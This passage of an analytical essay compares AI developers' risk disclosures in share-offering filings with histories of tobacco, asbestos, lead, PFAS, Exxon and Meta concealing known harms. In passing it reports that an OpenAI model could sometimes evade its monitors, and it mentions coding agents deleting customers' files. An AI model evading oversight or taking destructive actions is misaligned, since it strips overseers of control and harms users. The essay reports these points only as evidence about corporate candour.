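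Some of Chakravorti's examples are unfair to Anthropic. It had no duty, for example, to tell its investors about a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, or about Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI. But the general point is sound. A prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares, and they cannot lose more than they paid, however many other people a disaster hurts. Harm to outsiders is an externality, and it becomes material only if lawsuits, regulators or angry customers are likely to turn it into a loss for the company.

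According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The risk for shareholders is therefore that AI will not take over AI research, whereas many people who worry about catastrophe fear that it will.

Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot". He says the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. Mills, by contrast, calls the filing "unusually candid". They are judging it by different standards. Anthropic's filing is extraordinary next to those of other companies. But Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and "could pose" is very mild wording for someone who believes that. Whether this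 counts as playing down a known risk is debatable, because Amodei's figure is a personal judgement that no existing test can check.

Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic, to sound like a normal company, understates how much it would sacrifice for safety. He took the S-1 filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed training its next model. A company courting investors may therefore play down its caution as well as its dangers. An investor who disliked the delay could reasonably ask why the filing had not made it sound more likely.

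### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, filed a few months before Anthropic, and its risk factors cover a product already on sale. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* quotes the company's description of its Grok chatbot's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as designed to produce "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs". MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) quotes its warning that Spicy Mode brings "heightened risks", listing harm to SpaceX's reputation first, followed by risks such as explicit content and misinformation. Satter, Wang and Dastin, who saw a prospectus in April, reported that the company might lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images from xAI.

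SpaceX's filing shows that a company can warn investors about a risk while still selling the feature that causes it. Securities law required only the warning. Outside shareholders are also poorly placed to demand more because, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, Elon Musk can elect the entire board as long as he holds most of the votes.

Investors do not always reward silence, and some wanted SpaceX to disclose more. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter in which SOC Investment Group objected that the filing omitted Musk's post saying xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. The group also asked whether SpaceX should have checked if xAI had lost value. But these questions were about whether xAI was worth its price, and an investor could get full answers without learning anything about whom Grok might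 harm.

OpenAI filed for its own offering in June 2026, when it was worth $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Companies may file confidentially, as Anthropic also did, but they must publish the document at least 15 days before they start pitching the shares to investors. An offering could also put pressure on OpenAI's structure. In October 2025 the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware on a reorganisation that left its non-profit foundation in control of a public benefit corporation. If that structure got in the way of a good price, a critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask to change the agreement.

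### Companies that mention no AI risk

Most large companies disclose far less about AI than Anthropic does. *Unmitigated?*, a study by researchers mostly at MIT, covered the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and a random 100 from those ranked 101 to 1,000. It used 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model picked out passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked every classification.

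Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. Among the top 100, 41% acknowledged that AI might discriminate, but only 6% mentioned that people might rely on it too much or use it unsafely. None acknowledged that competition might lead developers to release unsafe systems. There was no correlation between how severe 272 experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it.

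A company that acknowledges no risks is not necessarily concealing any. A mining company may have no evidence that its AI systems endanger anyone, and it has no duty to tell investors about a small danger. Such companies make up much of the silent group. The 25 companies in the top 100 from mining, farming, construction and most heavy manufacturing acknowledged an average of 0.6 risks each, compared with 7.1 for companies in the information sector. The study covers what companies publish, so it cannot show what they know. When the researchers emailed 173 companies to ask for corrections, only 16 replied.

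Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment. That omission is harder to excuse for them than for other companies, because developers are better placed than anyone to find evidence of misalignment. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because neither had yet listed its shares.

### Why some companies advertise danger

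Anthropic and OpenAI have warned the public about AI for years, which is odd if companies profit from staying quiet. Amodei says the warnings are sincere. In a November 2025 interview with the American television programme *60 Minutes*, he said that AI companies that kept quiet could end up like the cigarette and opioid makers, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them.

Others see such warnings as marketing. An article on the website The State of AI argues that existential risk has been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", since it set the company apart from its rivals as the one that cared about safety. Warning that a model could bring down an electricity grid also suggests that it is capable enough to handle a company's accounts. The article argues that the S-1 made such talk riskier, because officers and directors had to sign it. But their legal risk lay mainly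 in warning too little, so the filing is better evidence that Anthropic was afraid to leave the danger out than that it believes in it.

A third group of critics, including the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks that warnings about the future draw attention away from harms that AI is causing now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made a similar argument in March 2023 against an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They objected that the letter focused on imaginary future systems and ignored exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power.

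These explanations can all be true of the same company, since its researchers may be frightened while its sales team is pleased with the publicity. But a company that exaggerates danger to sell its products should sound calmer in its private documents than in public. Outsiders have compared the two in only one case, Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research, and the private version was more worrying. This is evidence against the marketing explanation, but only for one risk at one company.

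A company that warned of danger as a form of marketing would publicise risks that make its product sound powerful, such as skill at hacking, and avoid those that make it sound faulty. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity may or may not have been marketing. OpenAI's admission that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, and Anthropic's publication of a poor self-harm score, are much harder to explain that way.

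Another test of a company's sincerity is how it responds to rules that would cost it money. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays accusations that Anthropic worked against several proposed regulations, including whistleblower protections and penalties that would apply before any harm occurred, while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. If they are true, they count against its sincerity, but a company can honestly think a particular bill is bad. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic's lobbyists had opposed measures that its own researchers privately thought necessary.

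If talk of extinction diverts attention from the present harms of AI, people who hear it should worry less about those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with about 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The results for the 13 large developers in *Unmitigated?* do not fit the idea of diversion well either, since most acknowledged discrimination and hardly any mentioned misalignment. But neither study shows how such warnings affect legislators, who have far less time to spend on AI than its critics would like.

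## Tobacco, asbestos, lead, PFAS and fossil fuels: what the makers knew and when

Amodei warned that AI companies that kept quiet about risks could end up like the cigarette makers. Critics of the AI industry also cite tobacco, usually along with asbestos, lead, PFAS and fossil fuels. In each of these five industries, at least one company had evidence of harm decades before outsiders could read it.

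| Industry | First internal evidence | Public position | Papers surfaced | How they surfaced | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1953: a chemist at R. J. Reynolds concludes that published studies tend to link heavy smoking with lung cancer | There is no proof that smoking causes lung cancer (1954) | 1994 | A leak, then lawsuits | 41 years |
| Asbestos | By 1935: executives discuss keeping asbestos disease out of a trade magazine | No warning labels until 1964 | 1977 | Lawsuits by sick workers | 42 years |
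| Leaded petrol | 1922: the president of General Motors calls the lead additive very poisonous in a letter | Leaded exhaust does not endanger the public (1920s to 1960s) | From the 1980s | Historians, partly using court files | About 60 years |
| PFAS (DuPont and 3M) | 1961: a DuPont toxicologist reports enlarged livers in rats | There is no known evidence that workers' exposure is harmful (1981) | About 2000 | A farmer's lawsuit | About 40 years |
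| Fossil fuels (Exxon) | 1977: a company scientist briefs executives on global warming | The science is too uncertain to justify drastic measures (2000) | 2015 | Journalists | 38 years |

The lag is the time between the earliest evidence in the surviving papers and the first large release of those papers. It does not measure how long the public went without any warning. From 1950, anyone with access to a medical library could read about smoking and lung cancer, but there was very little to read about PFAS until the 1980s.

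### Cigarettes

In 1950 British and American researchers found that people with lung cancer were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. In 1953 two of the Americans, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham, worked with their colleague Adele Croninger to produce tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their backs. Tobacco shares fell, and that December the heads of the leading companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm.

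On January 4, 1954, US tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research.

Claude Teague, the chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had finished his survey of the published studies 11 months earlier. In 1958 three British tobacco scientists toured American laboratories, including the tobacco companies' own, and reported that nearly everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963 the top lawyer at another company, Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1969 someone at Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" to describe the company's strategy.

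To manufacture doubt, a company only has to persuade the public that scientists still disagree, and its customers may be glad to believe it. In 1956 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that lung cancer killed about 1.66 in every 1,000 heavy smokers among British doctors each year, compared with 0.07 in every 1,000 non-smokers, which made the risk about 24 times as high. But more than 998 of every 1,000 heavy smokers did not die of lung cancer in a given year, so a smoker looking for reassurance could find plenty of healthy ones.

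In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers reported on internal documents that an insider had copied, and by the end of the decade state lawsuits had forced the companies to release tens of millions of pages.

The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in a 1,683-page opinion that they had broken the racketeering law by conspiring to deceive the public. She found that they had falsely denied the health effects of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine, their control of nicotine levels and their marketing to young people, and that they had suppressed and destroyed information. An appeals court upheld her findings of liability in 2009.

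The remedies were much weaker than the findings. The racketeering law allowed only measures to prevent future violations, so Kessler could not make the companies give up past profits or pay for programmes to help smokers quit, but she did order them to publish corrections. After years of appeals over the wording, the corrections appeared on shop counters in July 2023, 69 years after the Frank Statement.

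### Asbestos and leaded petrol

In 1935 the editor of a trade magazine called *Asbestos* asked whether it could print something about asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that was killing asbestos workers. Sumner Simpson, who ran the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at its rival Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The companies then paid for research at a laboratory in New York State on the condition that it publish nothing without their consent. British doctors had been describing the disease in medical journals since the 1920s, but few American workers read those journals. Simpson's letters came to light in 1977, when workers' lawyers obtained them.

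The acute danger of leaded petrol became public much faster. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and newspapers covered the deaths closely. The remaining dispute was whether small amounts of lead in exhaust harmed everyone else. For about 40 years the leading authority on that question was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the additive. He held that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the product.

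Much of what historians know about these industries comes from lawsuits. *Combining Social Science and Environmental Health Research for Community Engagement* describes how Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner wrote about lead using papers they received while working on litigation. They later put millions of pages on industrial poisons, including asbestos, into an online archive.

### PFAS and the use of silence

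PFAS are a family of more than 12,000 synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water and hardly break down in the environment or the body. Manufacturers have used them in non-stick pans, stain-resistant fabrics and firefighting foam. DuPont bought one of them, known as C8 or PFOA, from 3M and used it to make Teflon. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) compared the published research with all 39 documents in a collection that the lawyer Robert Bilott had obtained by suing DuPont.

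In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers even at low doses, and advised staff to handle them "with extreme care". By 1970 the company's laboratory had found C8 highly toxic when inhaled. In 1979 it gave two dogs a single dose of C8, and both died two days later.

In 1978 a DuPont doctor reported that raised liver enzymes were nearly four times as common among employees who worked near Teflon as among those who worked elsewhere. DuPont had two laboratories recheck the samples. Their results were correlated, but the laboratories defined "normal" differently, and DuPont adopted the more permissive range. It then reported internally that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a health problem.

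Around 1980 DuPont surveyed eight pregnancies among workers exposed to C-8, a PFAS chemical. Two of the babies had been born with eye defects, and a third baby had PFAS in its umbilical cord blood. About 3% of all babies have a major birth defect, so the chance of two or more in eight births is roughly 2%. Eight births are too few to be conclusive, but 3M had recently seen eye defects in the young of exposed rats, which made the result harder to dismiss. DuPont moved women away from the chemical, but in 1981 it told employees that it knew of "no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8". This minimised a known risk, since the statement was defensible only on a narrow reading of "caused".

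Gaber and colleagues conclude that the PFAS makers relied more on "the production of silence" than on manufacturing doubt. Their search found only 66 papers on PFAS toxicity from before 1980, so the companies had very little published evidence to cast doubt on. Staying silent also meant not following up on their own findings. According to *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, 3M's researchers were finding PFAS in fish in the 1970s, but such discoveries did little to prompt deeper study. Once outsiders began to investigate, silence was no longer enough, and the industry's methods became more like those of the tobacco companies. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites internal papers on a strategy to "command the science".

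The PFAS evidence has limits. A plaintiff's lawyer gathered the 39 documents to win a case, and DuPont's other files may contain more reassuring results. The companies also disclosed some findings. In 1980, 3M's medical director published a paper showing that fluorochemicals had built up in workers' blood. Gaber and colleagues say in one part of their paper that the industry was 40 years ahead of public health researchers, and in another that it was at least 21 years ahead. The 40-year figure fits if the gap is measured to 2011, when firm evidence of human disease appeared, but journals had been publishing animal studies showing liver damage since the 1980s.

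The delay was cheap for DuPont, and an executive who foresaw all the later payments in 1981 might still have decided to say nothing. In 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of failing to report what it knew. DuPont settled for $10.25 million and $6.2 million of environmental projects, which together came to less than 2% of its yearly revenue from PFOA. In 2017 more than 3,500 people with injury claims received a settlement of $670.7 million. At the 10% discount rate used earlier for the student chatbot, that was worth only about $22 million in 1981. Later settlements with water suppliers were far larger. 3M alone agreed in 2023 to pay at least $10.3 billion, which at the same rate was worth about $190 million in 1981.

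### Exxon's forecasts

The Exxon case is unusual because the company's scientists made numerical predictions, which outsiders can now check. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every publicly available internal company document on global warming and every paper on it that the company had disclosed. Twelve of these, dated 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 temperature projections. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections and took the other four from outside research.

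Supran and colleagues first compared the predicted warming per decade with the warming later measured. They counted a projection as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero, and ten of the 16 projections met this test.

This test can be unfair to a good climate model, because a forecast may go wrong only because people burned more or less fuel than its makers assumed. The second test therefore looked at how much warming each projection implied for a given amount of extra trapped heat:

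warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in trapped heat in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is ΔF when carbon dioxide doubles. If the temperature rises by 0.9°C while trapped heat rises by 1.8 watts, the formula gives 1.85°C per doubling. Twelve of the 16 projections passed this test. The pass rate changes slightly when projections from the same graph or table are grouped, so the overall result is a range of 63% to 83%.

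A vague forecast passes such tests more easily than a precise one, because its confidence interval is wider. Supran and colleagues therefore also gave each projection a skill score, which depends on how far its central line missed:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of predicting no change)

If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade, a projection of 0.25°C would have a skill of 75%, because its error is a quarter of the error in a forecast of no warming. The 16 projections averaged 67%, and those from the company's own models averaged 72% on the first measure and 75% on the second. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists averaged 69%. The oldest Exxon projection, from 1977, predicted too much warming and scored below zero on the second measure. A 1982 projection that Exxon had circulated widely among its managers scored 82% on the first measure.

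In public, Exxon's leaders ignored this work. Lee Raymond, its chief executive, wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013. Exxon's own scientists had never cast doubt on whether human-caused warming would happen. Their margin of error was 21%, close to the 16% that independent academics reported.

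Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so Exxon did not conceal the basic science. The company minimised the risk by contradicting its own researchers, who knew roughly what everyone else in the field knew. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, and Mobil made some of the best-known statements of doubt before then, although a 1988 Exxon memo did recommend that the company "emphasize the uncertainty".

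Supran and Oreskes are not neutral. Both have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has campaigned against Exxon, helped fund the study. But the researchers described their method in enough detail for a critic to rerun it. Dozens of American cities, counties and states have accused Exxon and other companies of deceiving the public, and those remain allegations unless a court upholds them. In 2019 a New York judge cleared ExxonMobil in a much narrower case, about whether it had misled investors on how it accounted for future climate rules.

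### How closely AI products resemble these

The argument for outside rules starts from the premise that developers learn of risks before anyone else. Of the five histories, only that of PFAS clearly fits this premise. Tobacco executives learned about cancer largely from published studies, and Exxon knew about as much as university researchers did. So a company can mislead people for decades without knowing anything outsiders don't. AI developers are probably closer to DuPont, which made PFAS, at least in what they know from their unreleased models and logs.

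The harms from all five products were slow to appear. Lung cancer usually develops decades after a person starts smoking, and asbestos can take 40 years to cause a tumour. Some AI failures are immediate, such as when a coding agent deletes a customer's files in seconds and leaves a log. Others, such as dependence on a chatbot or the loss of an unpractised skill, could take years to show. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nobody has yet used a modern chatbot for five years. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the model that caused a slow harm may no longer exist by the time anyone measures it. By contrast, a researcher studying smoking could still buy a cigarette much like those of 1954.

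Slow harms are also hard to trace to a cause. Asbestos was a partial exception because it causes mesothelioma, a cancer that is otherwise very rare, so a doctor who sees a case can reasonably suspect asbestos. But the harms that people attribute to chatbots, such as loneliness and delusions, were all common before chatbots existed. Conversation records help by showing what the chatbot wrote, but they don't show what the user would have done without it.

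A company's own research matters most when outsiders cannot obtain the product. Any laboratory could buy cigarettes, but until at least 1990 outside laboratories could not buy the radioactively labelled PFOA they needed to trace the chemical through the body. A released AI model falls between these cases, because anyone can query it but only the developer can see how millions of people use it. Outsiders studying an unreleased model are in much the same position as toxicologists were with PFOA.

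AI companies resemble these earlier manufacturers least in their sunk investment. They have committed enormous sums, as Anthropic's filing shows, but mostly to computers that can run a safer model as easily as a dangerous one. Tobacco companies had no safe cigarette to switch to, and Exxon could not make its oil harmless. If users become dependent on a chatbot because it flatters them, the developer can train it to flatter less, though people may then use it less. The comparison with tobacco is much closer if the danger is inseparable from what customers are paying for. A model that is good at finding security flaws will help attackers as well as defenders, and no retraining will completely separate the two uses.

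### Which companies end up in the history books

The five industries are well known because their internal documents became public. We can't use them to estimate how often companies play down known risks, because they are examples only of companies that were exposed.

A list of known scandals doesn't show how often companies hide risks, because it leaves out the companies that disclosed a risk or quietly fixed it, as well as those that hid one successfully. An estimate based on the list alone could be too high or too low. For example, if 200 companies each find a worrying result about a product, 50 hide it, and a third of those are exposed, there will be about 17 scandals. A third is roughly the detection rate that Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud. There will also be 17 scandals if only 20 companies hide the result and 17 of them are caught. The historical record would look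 the same in both cases, although a quarter of the companies hid something in the first and a tenth in the second.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read early evidence. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who were also told how it ended judged that ending more likely than those who were not. Readers of DuPont's 1970 memo have the same problem, because many industrial chemicals are toxic when inhaled, and any large chemical company must have many alarming results on file about substances that never hurt anyone outside a laboratory. AI developers now publish dozens of worrying test results with each new model. If one of those risks leads to a disaster, the paragraph about it will look like a plain warning, and people will forget the other results.

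This objection applies less to the Exxon study than to most, because Supran and colleagues scored every projection they could find, including the bad ones. Gaber and colleagues had only the 39 documents that a lawyer had chosen to keep.

### The Ford Pinto memo

The Ford Pinto, a small car that went on sale in 1970, is probably the most famous example of a company trading lives for money. In *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977), the journalist Mark Dowie reported that Ford had known the fuel tank would burst in rear-end crashes, and estimated that 500 to 900 people had burned to death as a result. He wrote that Ford had put off a cheap repair because of an internal cost-benefit analysis.

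Mother Jones printed the calculation separately in 1977, as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage*. It valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, for a total of $49.5 million. Fitting an $11 part to each of 12.5 million vehicles would have cost $137 million. The comparison looks like proof that Ford had decided to let 180 people die.

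But the heading on the calculation refers to a rollover test, and the Pinto's notorious fires followed rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were one year's cars and light trucks from every manufacturer, not just Ford's Pintos. Ford's staff wrote the memo in 1973 to persuade the regulator, NHTSA, not to adopt a proposed rule, and they took the value of a life from NHTSA's figures. They compared costs and benefits to society, not the cost of a repair with that of settling lawsuits. The Pinto had already been on sale for three years, so the memo cannot have influenced its design. Dowie did mention that Ford had sent the memo to the government, which most people who retell the story leave out. He also argued that the same part would have helped in both rollovers and rear-end collisions.

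The documented death toll is also lower than often claimed. NHTSA counted 27 deaths in Pintos that caught fire after rear-end crashes up to mid-1977, but did not establish how many would have survived without the fire. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) gives further figures from *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, a 1991 article by the law professor Gary Schwartz. The Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars on the road, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally. Its overall death rate in 1975 was 8.7% below the average for its class.

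Schwartz did not clear Ford completely. A separate analysis by Ford put the Pinto's death rate in rear-end crashes with fire about 22% above that of other small cars, although he warned that the comparison was distorted in several ways. *Polishing up the Pinto* also notes that the Chevrolet Vega passed rear-end tests that the Pinto failed. According to Mother Jones, Ford had crashed 11 cars before production began, and the tank stayed intact in only three, all of which had extra protection, in one case a piece of plastic that cost a dollar.

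In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy burned in a Pinto. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced amount in 1981. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a different crash. Ford knew of a risk and sold the car anyway, but the harm was much smaller than Dowie reported, and the memo that made the company infamous was about something else.

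### Silicone breast implants

People misjudged the size of the harm from the Pinto, but the main harm alleged from silicone breast implants may not have existed. By the early 1990s thousands of women believed that leaking silicone had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, such as lupus. Lawsuits brought out internal papers from Dow Corning, the largest maker, that looked damning. In 1983 one of its scientists had warned colleagues that the company had no valid long-term data on the safety of its gels. The American drug regulator took most silicone implants off the market in 1992, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy three years later because of the claims.

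Epidemiologists then compared women with and without implants. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, reviewed this research and found no good evidence that implants caused those diseases. But it found that implants often ruptured, hardened or caused infections, and that these problems sometimes required more surgery. The regulator let silicone implants back on the market in 2006, and later linked some implants to a rare cancer that had barely featured in the original lawsuits.

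Dow Corning still deserved criticism for selling an implant without good long-term data, but missing data is equally consistent with a safe product and a dangerous one. Internal papers can show that a company was careless or secretive without showing that its product caused the harm the plaintiffs alleged. Similarly, if an employee writes in a leaked memo that nobody has studied whether a chatbot makes teenagers depressed, the memo is evidence about the company's conduct, but the chatbot's effect on teenagers would still need to be studied.

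### What the history still supports

The five histories show that large, respectable companies can hold good evidence of serious harm and contradict it in public for decades. Companies did this in businesses as different as cigarettes and oil, and a court that examined the tobacco evidence at length found that the cigarette makers had done so. It is therefore not reasonable to argue that an AI developer would surely have spoken up if it knew of something serious.

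History is much weaker evidence of whether any particular developer is hiding something now. Premise 4 of the argument for outside rules, that earlier industries behaved this way, is therefore true only of some companies in some industries. That is a reason to check what developers tell the public, but not nearly enough reason to assume they are lying.

Nobody has yet found an equivalent of the tobacco industry's Frank Statement in an AI company's files, but the lags in the table make this weak evidence that none exists. None of the five industries volunteered its most damaging papers. They came out through lawsuits, leaks and the work of journalists and historians, typically about 40 years after the first internal evidence. If the papers on ChatGPT took as long to surface as the tobacco industry's did, they would appear in about 2063. They will probably appear much sooner, since people are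 already suing and many of the harms leave a written record.

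## Social media feeds and self-driving cars: the first AI products with a documentary record

Some AI products are older than ChatGPT, and courts and investigators have already examined their makers' files. Meta's Facebook and Instagram have used machine learning for years to predict which posts and accounts each user is most likely to react to. Driverless taxis and driver-assistance systems use it to recognise what is on the road.

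### Instagram and teenage girls

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal research from Facebook, now Meta, that Frances Haugen had copied before leaving the company. The most quoted slide, from 2019, was headed "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

The figure came from a survey of about 22,400 Instagram users in six countries. The researchers listed 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and poor body image, and asked people who had one of them whether Instagram made it better, worse or neither. Of the teenage girls with body image problems, 32% said worse, 22% said better and 46% said neither.

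Meta replied that the press had misread the findings. The "one in three" figure referred only to girls who already had body image problems, which the slide's heading did not make clear. For each of the other 11 problems, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. A separate survey of about 2,500 British and American teenagers found that 13% of the British users with suicidal thoughts, and 6% of the American ones, traced them to Instagram. Meta said this came to about 1% of everyone in the survey, and that some of its research had involved only 40 teenagers.

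Meta was right about the arithmetic. If 30% of girls have body image problems, a third of them is about 10% of all girls, though that is still a lot. The survey's bigger weakness is that it recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram, and they could be wrong in either direction. A girl who feels worse after an hour of scrolling may have picked up her phone because she was already miserable. Another may say Instagram cheers her up without noticing that it keeps her awake.

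The survey made harm to some girls a known risk, though it didn't prove harm. In March 2021 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that research showed social apps could have positive mental health benefits. Two months later the head of Instagram told reporters that its effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". Both statements had some support in the company's research, but both left out the result on body image and so minimised the risk, whatever the two men intended.

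### The study that Meta stopped

Meta started an experiment called Project Mercury in 2019, according to Morris in *Allegations against Meta*. An experiment is better evidence than asking people what they think is making them unhappy. The results became public in November 2025 through court filings by American school districts that are suing Meta and other companies. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes an internal document reporting that people who gave up Facebook for a week had "lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison".

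The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. Firstpost quotes an employee who disagreed and wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee asked whether Meta would look like the cigarette makers. HackerNoon reported that Meta has said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The plaintiffs chose these quotations to help their case, so the quotations may not represent what most staff thought.

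Meta's objection to the method is reasonable. People who give up Facebook know they have, and those who have read that it causes depression may expect to feel better. But a company that doubts a worrying result can design a more reliable study, and few organisations were better placed than Meta to run one.

Meta did take part in a much larger experiment before the 2020 US election. People who stayed off Facebook for six weeks reported better emotional well-being than people who stayed off for one, by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The participants knew which group they were in, so the true effect could be smaller. However, a small average effect may include a large effect on a few people. Academics published this result in 2025, so Meta did not suppress all research of this kind.

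### The trials of 2026

Two juries ruled against Meta in the same week of March 2026. In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman said that social media had addicted her as a child and worsened her mental health. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. The jury also found that the companies had acted with malice, which here includes highly egregious conduct, so it could add punitive damages. Good Morning America (2026) reported that two jurors sided with the companies on every question about negligence and failure to warn.

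The total award was $6 million, half of it punitive. Meta must pay 70% of each half, or $4.2 million in total. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July.

The New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its apps, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The jury imposed a $375 million penalty under the state's consumer protection law. According to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026), this was the maximum of $5,000 for each of 37,500 young users on each of two counts, which were misrepresenting how safe the platforms were and "unconscionable practices".

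The state wanted the jury to count all 207,800 teenagers who used the sites each month. But the judge instructed jurors to count only people under 18 who used a platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The jury's figure was about 18% of the state's. The jury did not explain it, but presumably thought most teenagers would have used Instagram anyway.

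The judge then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that the whole community shares. In August he ruled that it had, and ordered it to pay $567 million more, mainly for treatment. The ruling, New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), describes what Meta's staff had found:

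- By 2018 an internal report had called features such as autoplay and endless scrolling "addictive-like".
- In June 2019 an internal test found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children in order to abuse them, were teenagers.
- In August 2022 a presentation reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. For 7.4%, this included using it at hours when most people would be asleep.

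Meta published regular reports on how much content broke its rules. But its home page had no direct link to them, and app users had to go through several menus to reach them. An expert witness testified that the reports measured how well Meta detected problems rather than how often teenagers encountered them. The judge found these disclosures inadequate. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that it has "been transparent about the challenges" of removing harmful content. Meta said it would appeal.

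The judge granted only part of what the state asked for. He found that Meta's platforms were valuable to many people, refused to interfere with their algorithms, and reduced the payment because other companies shared the blame. He also ordered Meta to stop its chatbots from having romantic conversations with children.

New Mexico's second case, over privacy, misinformation and hate speech, cost Meta far more. In September 2026 a jury found that the company had lied willfully on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. In October a different judge ordered it to pay $25 billion. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the judge found Facebook had continued to make promises after its employees warned that it could not keep them. In 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was found to have harvested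 users' data, Facebook promised to tell people when an app had misused theirs, but it notified the users of two apps out of thousands.

The state's attorney general expects Meta to appeal, which could take three or four years. The debt grows by 15% a year, so Meta would owe about $40 billion if it lost after four years. This growth reduces the gain from paying later, on which the earlier economic argument depends.

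Meta's shares rose 5% in early after-hours trading following the March verdict in New Mexico, The Durango Herald reported. The two awards in that case total $942 million, which is less than six days' profit for Meta, based on the $60 billion it made in 2025. The $25 billion penalty equals about five months' profit.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

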